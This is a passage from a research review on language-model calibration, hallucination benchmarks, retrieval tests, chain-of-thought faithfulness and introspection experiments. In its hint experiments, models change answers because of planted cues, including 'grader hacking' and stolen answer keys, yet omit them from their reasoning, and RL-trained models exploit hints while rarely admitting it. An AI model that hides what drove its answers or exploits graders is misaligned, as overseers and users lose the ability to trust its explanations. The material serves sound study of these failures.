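On the unfamiliar sets, rewarding the model only for correct answers made its calibration worse than the base model's. OpenAI reported a similar problem in its GPT-4 technical report. Base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the report as evidence that chat training harms calibration, even when accuracy improves.

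This is partly because of what each kind of training rewards. A base model is trained with a logarithmic penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Because the text is fixed, the model can't avoid the penalty by choosing a token it knows to be wrong, and it does best by matching the true probabilities.

Rewarding a model only for right answers tends to make its token probabilities overconfident. Suppose a model correctly gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. If it chooses between them in those proportions, it will be right 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). If it always chooses A, it will be right 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes the token probability of A towards 100%, although A is no more likely to be right than before. The reward also doesn't depend on any confidence the model writes, so nothing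 corrects a model that always claims to be certain.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained further on example replies were both trained with the same logarithmic penalty. They were better calibrated than the third version, which had also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Huang and colleagues likewise traced much of the growth in confident errors to training on preferences and on rewards for right answers.

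Human preferences can also introduce bias. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a *reward model* learns to predict which replies people prefer and scores the chatbot's answers. If it scores confident wording higher, the chatbot learns to sound confident whether or not it is right. Damani and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who tried to counter this by including stated confidence in the reward model's training.

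*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) raises the possibility that the chat format also contributes to overconfidence. It reports that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when it presents the same answer as the user's.

Reinforcement learning does not always ruin a model's confidence, however. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. One copied correct solutions from a stronger model, another earned rewards for right answers, and the third wrote its own solutions while the stronger model supplied better token probabilities (on-policy distillation). The researchers measured how concentrated the token probabilities were before, during and after the reasoning,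 without asking the models to state their confidence.

| | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Copied solutions | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Rewards for right answers | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the model trained on rewards tended to be more confident about problems it would fail than about ones it would solve. After reasoning, its confidence was more useful than the other models', because keeping only the solutions it was most confident in improved the vote by 5.4 points. The same filter lowered the accuracy of the copied-solutions and distillation models. During reasoning, confidence was most useful in the copied-solutions model, where it helped software abandon bad attempts early. The distillation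 model eventually became more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones.

The score before reasoning depends only on the first token of the solution. That token may often be part of a stock opening, so its probability could carry little information about the problem. Li and colleagues also tested only mathematics and one family of 7-billion-parameter models. Still, a developer who checks only a model's confidence in its final answers could miss a large drop in its ability to predict success beforehand. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning.

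### Models that use only a few numbers

RLCR can reward only the confidence values that a model writes. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three open models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and stated confidence was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. After RLCR, one of the models, Qwen3-8B, still mostly stated one of a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

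The arithmetic of training helps explain this. Suppose the model writes number $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, that this number earns an expected reward of $u_i$, and that the average reward over all the numbers it writes is $J$. The pressure to write number $i$ more often is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Training only weakly reinforces a confidence figure that the model rarely writes, even if that figure is the best one. Suppose a model gets a question right 30% of the time. If it writes "95%" in 99 responses out of 100 and "30%" in the other, training pushes it towards "30%" about 25 times more weakly than if it wrote each figure half the time.

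Wang, Luo and colleagues dealt with this by teaching the model to use more confidence values before RLCR began. They sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's score, which was 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model got a question right 60% of the time, its right answers had a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%, so the average target across all 50 answers was 60%. They chose training examples so that every target appeared equally often. The model learned to state its confidence from both right and wrong answers, but learned reasoning only from the right ones.

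With this preparation, RLCR's calibration error fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. Discrimination improved less, from 0.824 to 0.863 and from 0.694 to 0.713. (The paper says that RLCR alone doesn't improve discrimination during training, but its own results show an AUROC of 0.824 on mathematics after RLCR, up from 0.719 before.)

This may explain why, in the original RLCR experiments by Damani and colleagues, RLCR reduced calibration error on HotpotQA less for Qwen3-8B than for Qwen2.5-7B, which had no chat training. Qwen3-8B's error was 0.36 with ordinary training and 0.23 with RLCR, while Qwen2.5-7B's was 0.37 with ordinary training and 0.03 with RLCR.

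### Learning from graded answers

Before RLCR, researchers usually had a model answer questions, graded the answers, and trained it on the results. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) did this with GPT-3 and arithmetic in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They divided the problems into types, such as adding three-digit numbers, and measured how often GPT-3 got each type right. They then trained it on about 10,000 of its own answers, each labelled with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem.

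Lin and colleagues trained the model to state its confidence using only addition and subtraction problems, then tested it on multiplication and division and on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. On the questions with several answers, its stated confidence had a better Brier score (0.220) than token probabilities (0.374) or a constant confidence chosen on the training set (0.341). On multiplication and division, its stated confidence scored 0.155, about the same as the constant (0.153) and worse than token probabilities (0.104). This was a good first demonstration, but the confidence did not transfer reliably even within arithmetic.

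In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and Lin (2023) trained models to decline to answer instead of stating their confidence as a number. The method finds questions that the model gets wrong, then trains it to answer them with replies such as "I don't know" (*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, 2025). Zhang and colleagues report that this behaviour carried over to tasks outside the training data.

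Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that prompting alone is not enough. They prompted open models to judge their own answers to open-ended exam questions. More capable models were no better calibrated and only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Even the best prompted model did far worse than the weakest model the researchers had trained on graded answers.

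Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the other methods, although the main experiments used around 20,000. The training used LoRA, which adds a small number of adjustable weights to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training only a probe on the original model worked for multiple-choice questions but not well enough for open-ended ones. Penalising the trained model for moving too far from its original predictions cut the average calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised the AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%.

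An organisation whose users ask only about its own products can easily collect a thousand graded answers, but a general chatbot would need far more varied examples.

### An internal signal or the look of the question

The labels that Lin and colleagues used would reward a model for recognising hard types of problem even if it could not tell whether a particular answer was right. They report that simple cues, such as the size of the numbers, couldn't explain their results. Other methods face the same difficulty, because confidence that predicts errors well may be based on features of the question that anyone could see.

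*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) gives several examples of cues in a question that help predict whether a model can answer it. If a model is good at science and bad at history, the subject alone helps predict its errors. A question with two options is easier to guess than an open one. A question such as "What is a happy life?" is unanswerable for everyone, so recognising it as unanswerable tests reading comprehension, not self-knowledge. Seo and colleagues estimated how much such cues contribute to methods that predict errors from a model's activations, and found that existing methods rely on them heavily. These cues can stop predicting errors when the questions change.

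One way to separate the two explanations is to check whether another model can predict the errors equally well. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B to predict which exam questions it would answer correctly, and Qwen2.5 72B to predict which ones Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. These similar scores are limited evidence against self-knowledge, because Llama answers about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be just as accurate.

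Another of their results is more persuasive. They trained a small model on the graded answers of eight models and compared it with versions each trained on the answers of only one. The version trained on all eight had an AUROC 0.041 higher on average. Much of what predicts a model's errors must therefore be common to many models.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found a reason such comparisons might hide real self-knowledge. The models they tested were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a signal in one model that predicts its own success will usually predict the other model's success too. They trained probes on each model's activations and tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

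A model's own activations predicted its success on factual questions about 5% better than another model's did, but they had no advantage on mathematics. This makes sense if models of similar size find the same problems hard but remember different facts. The result also fits the small difference Kadavath and colleagues found between two models trained on different text.

Those experiments show that the activations contain some private information, but they don't show that RLCR trains a model to report it. Some questions in the HotpotQA training data lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them, which any careful reader could notice. RLCR's AUROC was 0.80 on a test set with the same gaps and 0.69 when both needed paragraphs were always present. It was 0.73 on trivia questions with no paragraphs at all, so the model must also have been using something other than missing paragraphs, but that could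 still have been how obscure the question looked.

The classifier that Damani and colleagues trained read only the question and the written solution, yet it distinguished correct from incorrect answers nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA and better than plain RLCR on mathematics. Most of the useful information may therefore be in the text. However, the classifier started as a copy of the same base model, so it may have had access to the same internal signals.

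A better test would be to train a model from another family to judge the RLCR model's answers, then compare its judgements with the RLCR model's stated confidence on factual questions that only one of the two models can answer. If the stated confidence were no more accurate than the judgements on these questions, it could still help users decide which answers to check, but it would be a forecast based on the text rather than a report of the model's own uncertainty.

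## How often released models guess when they do not know

Most of the training experiments used small open models. Outsiders who want to know how often the large commercial models guess have to ask them hard questions and count the guesses. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, does this with a test called AA-Omniscience.

### How AA-Omniscience works

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. They had a language model write the questions from authoritative sources, then revise or drop the faulty ones. For example, a question about which case "addressed remoteness of damage in contract law" had too many possible answers, so the revised question asked for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. They also tried the questions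 on leading models to make sure the set was hard enough. The results therefore describe how models behave near the limits of their knowledge, not how often they are wrong about everyday matters.

Models answer from memory, without web search. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and says that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is graded partly correct, "28.0" is graded incorrect, and a reply that gives no figure because the model isn't certain is graded not attempted.

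If a model gets $c$ questions right, $p$ partly right and $i$ wrong, and abstains on $a$, the test's two main measures are

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score uses the penalty rule with a penalty of one point, so answering raises a model's expected score when it is more than 50% sure. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined to answer. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of all answers that are wrong, which is usually much lower.

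Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of the test in October, after removing questions that had become too easy or were already public, correcting ambiguous or mistaken ones, and adding new ones. This version has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

### Results in autumn 2026

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Both ran at maximum effort, the setting that lets a model reason longest before it answers. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and two Google models come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), which the firm published in October. Those for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

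| Model and effort | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Net score | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79 | 12 | 57% | 67 | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65 | 17 | 50% | 48 | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 4–5 | 11% | 54 | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 2 | 4% | 46 | 96% |

(The numbers of wrong answers, Fable's hallucination rate and Opus's number of right answers follow from the firm's other figures and the two formulas. The last column leaves out partly correct answers.)

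The OpenAI and Anthropic models guessed wrongly on at least half of the questions they didn't get right, even though the prompt said that abstaining was better. The two Google models, which Google had so far given only to selected users, rarely guessed wrongly.

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gave fewer wrong answers, because it knew more and so had fewer questions to guess at. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy was second only to Fable's, somewhere between 65% and 79%, so its 59% hallucination rate means it gave between 12 and 21 wrong answers per 100 questions.

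*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives a much lower figure for Carbon than the 11% in the table. Voss doesn't mention an effort level, but Artificial Analysis lists Carbon at 4% on medium effort, so both figures are probably right, for different settings. Longer reasoning may lead the model to more answers that seem good enough to give, some of them wrong. Voss also describes Carbon as hallucinating at 4.2% "on factual questions", but the rate leaves out every question Carbon got right, so the share of all questions it got wrong must be lower.

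Rates can change quickly between models. GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92% on the older version of the test. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 51% and that its accuracy was 4 points higher. That is about 38 wrong answers per 100 questions for the older model and 19 for the newer one. A developer can evidently cut guessing a lot without giving up right answers. But the rate rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a rate of 59% on version 1.1 of the test, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra.

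The rate can also depend on the quality of the questions. Argon's rate was 15% on the older version of the question set and 4% on version 1.1 a month later, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed. Faulty questions may partly explain the difference. A model that answers only when it is sure makes few real mistakes, so questions with ambiguous or wrong reference answers will account for a larger share of its apparent mistakes.

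### Choosing between a bold model and a cautious one

Suppose two models each face 100 questions and give no partly correct answers.

| | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 45 |
| Hallucination rate | 59% | 4% |
| Wrong | 0.59 × 40 = 23.6 | 0.04 × 55 = 2.2 |
| Declined | 16.4 | 52.8 |
| Share of answers that are right | 72% | 95% |
| Net score | 36.4 | 42.8 |

If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses $k$ points, the bold model scores $60 - 23.6k$ and the cautious one $45 - 2.2k$. The bold model scores higher only when $k$ is below about 0.7, meaning that a wrong answer does less than about 70% as much harm as a right answer does good. With the four-point penalty Kalai and colleagues use as an example, the bold model scores −34.4 and the cautious one 36.2.

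A penalty that low is realistic for someone who can easily check an answer. If the bold model knows everything the cautious one knows, its extra answers are 15 right and 21.4 wrong, so about 41% of them are right. That may be useful to a programmer who can run a suggested command safely, or a lawyer who will look up any case before citing it. For a patient asking about a dose, or for software that passes the answer on without checking it, the extra answers do more harm than good. Someone with access to both models could ask the bold one only when the cautious one declines, and treat the reply as a lead to follow up.

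Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate may suit systems that can search, because such a model passes on the questions it can't answer. That seems right as long as searches add little time or expense. Out of 100 questions, the cautious model would send 53 to the search engine and the bold one only 16, but the bold model would answer another 24 incorrectly without searching.

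Real models can score almost the same when the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, even if one makes many more errors. On the older version of the test, GPT-6 Astra got 63% right and scored 43, while Argon got 50% right and scored 42, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Astra gave about 19 wrong answers per 100 questions and Argon gave 7 or 8. With a three-point penalty, Astra would score about 6 and Argon about 28.

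### Why a lower rate is not always better

A model that declines to answer every question has a hallucination rate of zero. On an earlier version of its results page, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The net score is harder to exploit this way. But only three of 36 models scored above zero on the original test, so a program that always abstained would have scored zero and come fourth.

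The rate also rises when a model makes guesses that are worth making. Take a model that gets 40 questions right and 6 wrong and declines 54, for a rate of 10% and a net score of 34. Suppose it had a 70% chance of being right on each of ten questions it declined. If it answered those, it could expect 7 more right answers and 3 more wrong ones, which would raise its net score to 38 but also its rate to 17%.

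Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models has this problem, because it gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 100% minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Suppose that in every 100 questions, Fable had correctly answered one that it actually declined. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, adding 0.10 points to its overall score. Its 12 wrong answers would be out of 20 questions it didn't get right instead of 21, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, taking away 0.14 points. Its overall score would therefore fall even though it answered one more question correctly. Using the net score or the number of wrong answers per 100 questions would avoid this.

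The test also can't show why a model guesses. Opus may have had poor internal evidence of which answers were wrong, or it may have had good evidence and answered anyway. In the second case, its developer could fix the problem with a stricter confidence threshold, and Opus would then be a better choice than Argon because it can answer more questions correctly.

### Chatbots asked the same questions every day

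In AA-Omniscience, each model answers each question once. Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times for a sample of models and found that their net scores barely changed, so one run is enough to rank models. Individual answers may still have varied between runs, because changes on different questions can cancel out in the total.

A user who asks once is exposed to that variation. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact spent ten weeks in 2026 asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. Its staff marked repeated responses to 22 questions by hand. Some asked for simple facts and others concerned contested civic subjects, such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact judged five things:

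- whether the claims were accurate
- whether the chatbot conveyed uncertainty and cited good sources
- whether the information was current
- whether the answer stayed materially the same from day to day and when the wording of the question changed
- whether answers on matters of public debate were balanced

The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the sensitive subjects. But some presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several gave one answer as if it applied across the UK when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Inconsistent answers were rarer, but Full Fact found a handful of clear cases, including a model that "abandoned a coherent answer altogether".

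Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong, but abstaining would be the wrong remedy for most of the errors found. A chatbot that has learned the English rule should give it and say that it applies in England, or ask where the user lives. An outdated figure may have been correct in the training text, in which case the model has no internal sign of a problem. It could still give the date of its information, or check the current figure if it can search.

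A chatbot's answers may also change from one day to the next for several reasons. The chatbot may be drawing at random from several answers it rates as plausible, its search may return different pages, or its developer may have updated it. Only the first would indicate the model's own uncertainty, and repeated sampling over a few minutes might miss the other two.

### Questions that the documents can't answer

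Companies often connect a model to a collection of documents and expect it to answer only from them. In this arrangement, called *retrieval-augmented generation*, software searches the documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Do Rosario and colleagues tested three such products in August 2026. They collected one web document for each of 1,000 short factual questions and found that for 18 questions the document didn't contain the answer. They used those 18 to test whether the products would decline to answer, and asked every question three times.

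| Product and underlying model | Answered when the documents lacked the answer | Declined, all questions | Right when it answered, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 Flash | 98.1% (53 of 54) | 0.2% | 97.0% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 | 22.2% (12 of 54) | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| CustomGPT.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7% (9 of 54) | 11.1% | 97.5% |

The products were almost equally accurate when they answered, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would miss the difference in how often they answered without support. The gap between Google's product and the other two is far too large to be chance, but the gap between OpenAI's and CustomGPT.ai's is only one question out of 18 and could be due to chance.

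Do Rosario and colleagues, who work for CustomGPT.ai, told the Google and OpenAI products to decline if the documents lacked the answer. They found afterwards that CustomGPT.ai's product had never received that instruction, which put it at a disadvantage. Google's product had received it, but still answered nearly every question whose answer wasn't in the documents. It was running a small model with minimal reasoning, so a larger Google model might do better.

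The test counts an unsupported answer as a failure even if it is true. Google's product got 33 of its 53 unsupported answers right, presumably from memory, because the questions were about public facts. The other 20 were wrong, an error rate of 38% compared with 3% over all its answers, and nothing in the test's design suggests that a user could have told the right answers from the wrong ones. The model could not answer questions about a company's private contracts from memory. Do Rosario and colleagues expect that it would invent answers instead, which is likely, but they didn't test it.

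CustomGPT.ai's product seems to have used a lack of sources as its signal to refuse. Leaving aside the 18 unsupported questions, 89% of its refusals came when the search had returned no sources to cite. This signal can detect a missing document, but it doesn't help when the search returns a misleading one. Nearly all the wrong answers from this product and Google's cited sources.

### What these tests leave out

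AA-Omniscience does not let models search, but many chatbots now can. Do Rosario and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 without any documents. It got 28.6% of the questions right, declined 16% and got about 55% wrong, which would be a hallucination rate of about 78%. The products with documents got only 2% to 3% wrong. That is a best case, since nearly every question had a document containing its answer. Still, it suggests that results from memory alone are a poor guide to how often a chatbot with good search will mislead its users. Those results remain relevant to whether a chatbot will search at all, because a model that overestimates its knowledge may not search.

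Each question in AA-Omniscience has a name, a date or a number as its answer, and each reply gets one grade. An ordinary chatbot reply may contain dozens of claims. If each of 20 claims independently has a 98% chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. In longer replies, it is therefore useful for a model to leave out doubtful claims or mark them as doubtful.

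Under the grading rules, a reply counts as "not attempted" only if it gives no answer. If 28.0 is incorrect, "I'm not sure, but possibly 28.0" is therefore marked wrong, just like a flat "28.0". A model that always answered but attached an accurate percentage confidence would have a very high hallucination rate, even though users could ignore answers below a threshold they chose. The hallucination rate doesn't measure how useful those percentages are, which requires the tests of calibration and discrimination used for stated confidence.

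## Whether a model's explanation matches how it reached the answer

Chatbots usually give reasons with their answers, and users often rely on those reasons when deciding what to believe. The reasons are a good guide only if they are faithful, or accurate in NIST's sense, meaning that they are why the model gave that answer. To check this, researchers need to know what influenced the answer without relying on the explanation, and the simplest way is to introduce an influence themselves.

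### Planting a hint

In a hint experiment, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that favours one option. If the model switches to that option when given the hint, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model mentions the hint in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering.

Turpin and colleagues began this line of research in 2023. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they showed models example questions whose correct answer was always the first option. The models then favoured the first option on new questions, but generally gave other reasons for their choices and didn't mention the pattern.

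In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate that an explanation is complete. Chen and colleagues also found that models that had learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

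### Repeating the test on newer models

Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open reasoning models, using 498 questions on academic subjects. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The five kinds that added text to the prompt changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning depended on the hint.

| Hint | What the prompt claims | Reasoning credits the hint |
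|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question list this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | The automatic grading system expects this option | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

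(The sixth hint moved the wrong answer to the first position. It changed only 186 answers, so Young left it out of this comparison.)

The models credited the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference. For example, two models with 32 billion parameters credited the hint in 56.3% and 81.0% of cases.

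In Young's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. This doesn't show that models have become more open, because Young worded the hints more explicitly, may have used an updated version of the model, and counted acknowledgements more broadly. Comparisons within Young's experiment are better evidence. The newer DeepSeek model scored 15 points higher than the older one, and the newer Qwen model 12 points higher than the older one.

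The rates also depend heavily on what counts as crediting a hint. Young's second method accepted any response containing a phrase such as "the professor believes" and sent only the remaining responses to a panel of three models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3%, while Claude gave 53.9%. Much of the gap probably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor, appears to solve the problem independently, and arrives at the professor's answer. A keyword search counts such reasoning as crediting the hint, although it may be the kind of misleading explanation the test is meant to catch.

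Even when the reasoning mentions a hint, the final answer often doesn't. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for keywords in 10,506 responses that a hint had changed. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint and the answer left it out. Both mentioned it in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. Young found a similar gap, but the conclusion that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement is too strong, because Young's prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply has no obvious place to say what influenced it. Whatever the cause, someone who sees only the final answer doesn't learn that the hint affected it.

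With Young's averages, a hint would change about 34 answers in every 100, and the reasoning would acknowledge the hint in 24 of those. If models acknowledge a hint only when it has changed their answer, the other 76 responses don't acknowledge it, and the hint changed the answer in 10 of them. If a response doesn't acknowledge the hint, the chance that the hint changed its answer is therefore about 14%, down from 34%.

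That estimate may be optimistic for ordinary use. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. All of Young's text hints were misleading, and many looked suspicious. A user's leading question looks normal, so a model may be less likely to mention that the question influenced its answer.

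### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Hint experiments can show that an explanation left something out, but not what the model did instead. To find that out, researchers have to look at the model's activations. In their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model adds 36 and 59 when it gives the answer straight away.

Claude used two routes in parallel. In one, it estimated the sum at around 92. In the other, it used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum must end in 5. Together these give 95, the only number ending in 5 that is within five of 92. This method does not involve carrying a one from the units to the tens.

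When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens. Claude had learned to describe addition from text written by people, who mostly carry the one, but it had learned to add by being corrected whenever it predicted the wrong number. That training never required its method to match its description.

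The explanation is therefore convincing and arithmetically correct, but wrong about how Claude reached the answer. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) distinguishes both plausibility and faithfulness from truthfulness, which means agreeing with the facts. A person can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, and truthfulness by checking it against a textbook. Judging faithfulness requires evidence about the model, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

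Herrera also writes that a faithful explanation avoids simplification, which seems too strict. "I estimated the size and worked out the last digit separately" leaves out nearly everything that happened inside Claude, but unlike "I carried the one", it describes only steps that Claude took.

The difference matters most for predicting errors. Someone who believed the explanation might expect Claude to go wrong by forgetting to carry. The two routes suggest that Claude could instead be wrong by exactly ten. If it estimated the size as 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85 rather than 95.

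A faithful explanation can also give the user little reason to believe the answer. A model that writes "I chose C because you told me a professor had" may be describing the cause accurately. The explanation is still useful, because the user then knows to check whether the professor was right.

### Testing whether a model can detect its own states

Claude's account of its addition might be wrong because models have no access at all to what happens inside them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this by changing a model's activations instead of its prompt. To find a pattern associated with a word such as "dust" or "poetry", Lindsey recorded the model's activations when it was about to respond to "Tell me about" followed by that word, then subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject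 a thought into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything.

To count as a success, the model had to report an injection and name the concept, in a coherent reply. It also had to report the injection before it wrote the word, because otherwise it could have noticed the word in its own output and inferred the rest. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when the pattern had the best strength and went into the best place, about two-thirds of the way through the model. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. (Zero in 100 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.)

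In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", Claude replied that it detected nothing and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When the injection was too strong, the model wrote about the concept without reporting the injection, or produced garbled text.

To check whether an injection simply makes Claude more likely to answer yes to anything, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which Claude normally answered no. Claude did not answer yes more often. The wording of the main question, however, affected the results. When Lindsey asked Claude whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, it answered yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of those without. Only 2 of the 50 replies with an injection suggested that Claude had detected the concept.

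In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the main test on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. The table includes a version of the model without the internal direction that makes it refuse requests, which they removed.

| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not given | about 20% | 0 in 100 |
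| Gemma 3 27B, base model | about 40% | not given | 42.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, chat model | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| The same, with refusals removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The base model reported an injection about as often without one as with one, so its 40% reporting rate is not evidence that it can detect injections. Chat training removed the false alarms, and the researchers traced this to learning from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They also found that one group of features pushes the model to answer no by default, and that an injection activates other features that suppress this group. This resembles the known-name mechanism in Claude, in which a familiar name turns off the model's default of declining to answer.

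Removing refusals made the model report many more injections, so chat training seems to have taught it to deny having unusual internal states even when signs of them are present. But false alarms become a problem when disturbances are rare. If one reply in 100 involved a disturbance, then in 10,000 replies the version without refusals would correctly report 64 of the 100 disturbances and raise about 720 false alarms, so only about 8% of its reports would be right.

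Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, got a similar improvement without altering the model. They injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which almost always denied that this had happened. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity to an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Even without the document, the researchers found clear signs of detection inside the model, but those signs faded in its last layers and the model almost never reported the injection.

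### What a detected injection proves

These experiments show that a model's reports can depend on its internal state, but a fairly crude mechanism could produce such reports. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that a Qwen model and a Llama model often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, frequently "apple". Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). A model that could detect that something was wrong, but not identify what, might be able to report that its reasoning had gone astray without being able to explain how.

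However, when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts, the model's reports did carry some information, 1.05 bits, about which one it was. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would carry $\log_2 9$, or about 3.17 bits, so the reports carried roughly a third of the maximum.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models may detect only that something is unusual. In the original test, the model was in an unusual state exactly when researchers had altered its activations (an "injection"), so it could report correctly by detecting either the injection or just the unusual state. Singh and colleagues added a third condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, without anyone directly altering its activations. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even though the instructions explained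 the difference.

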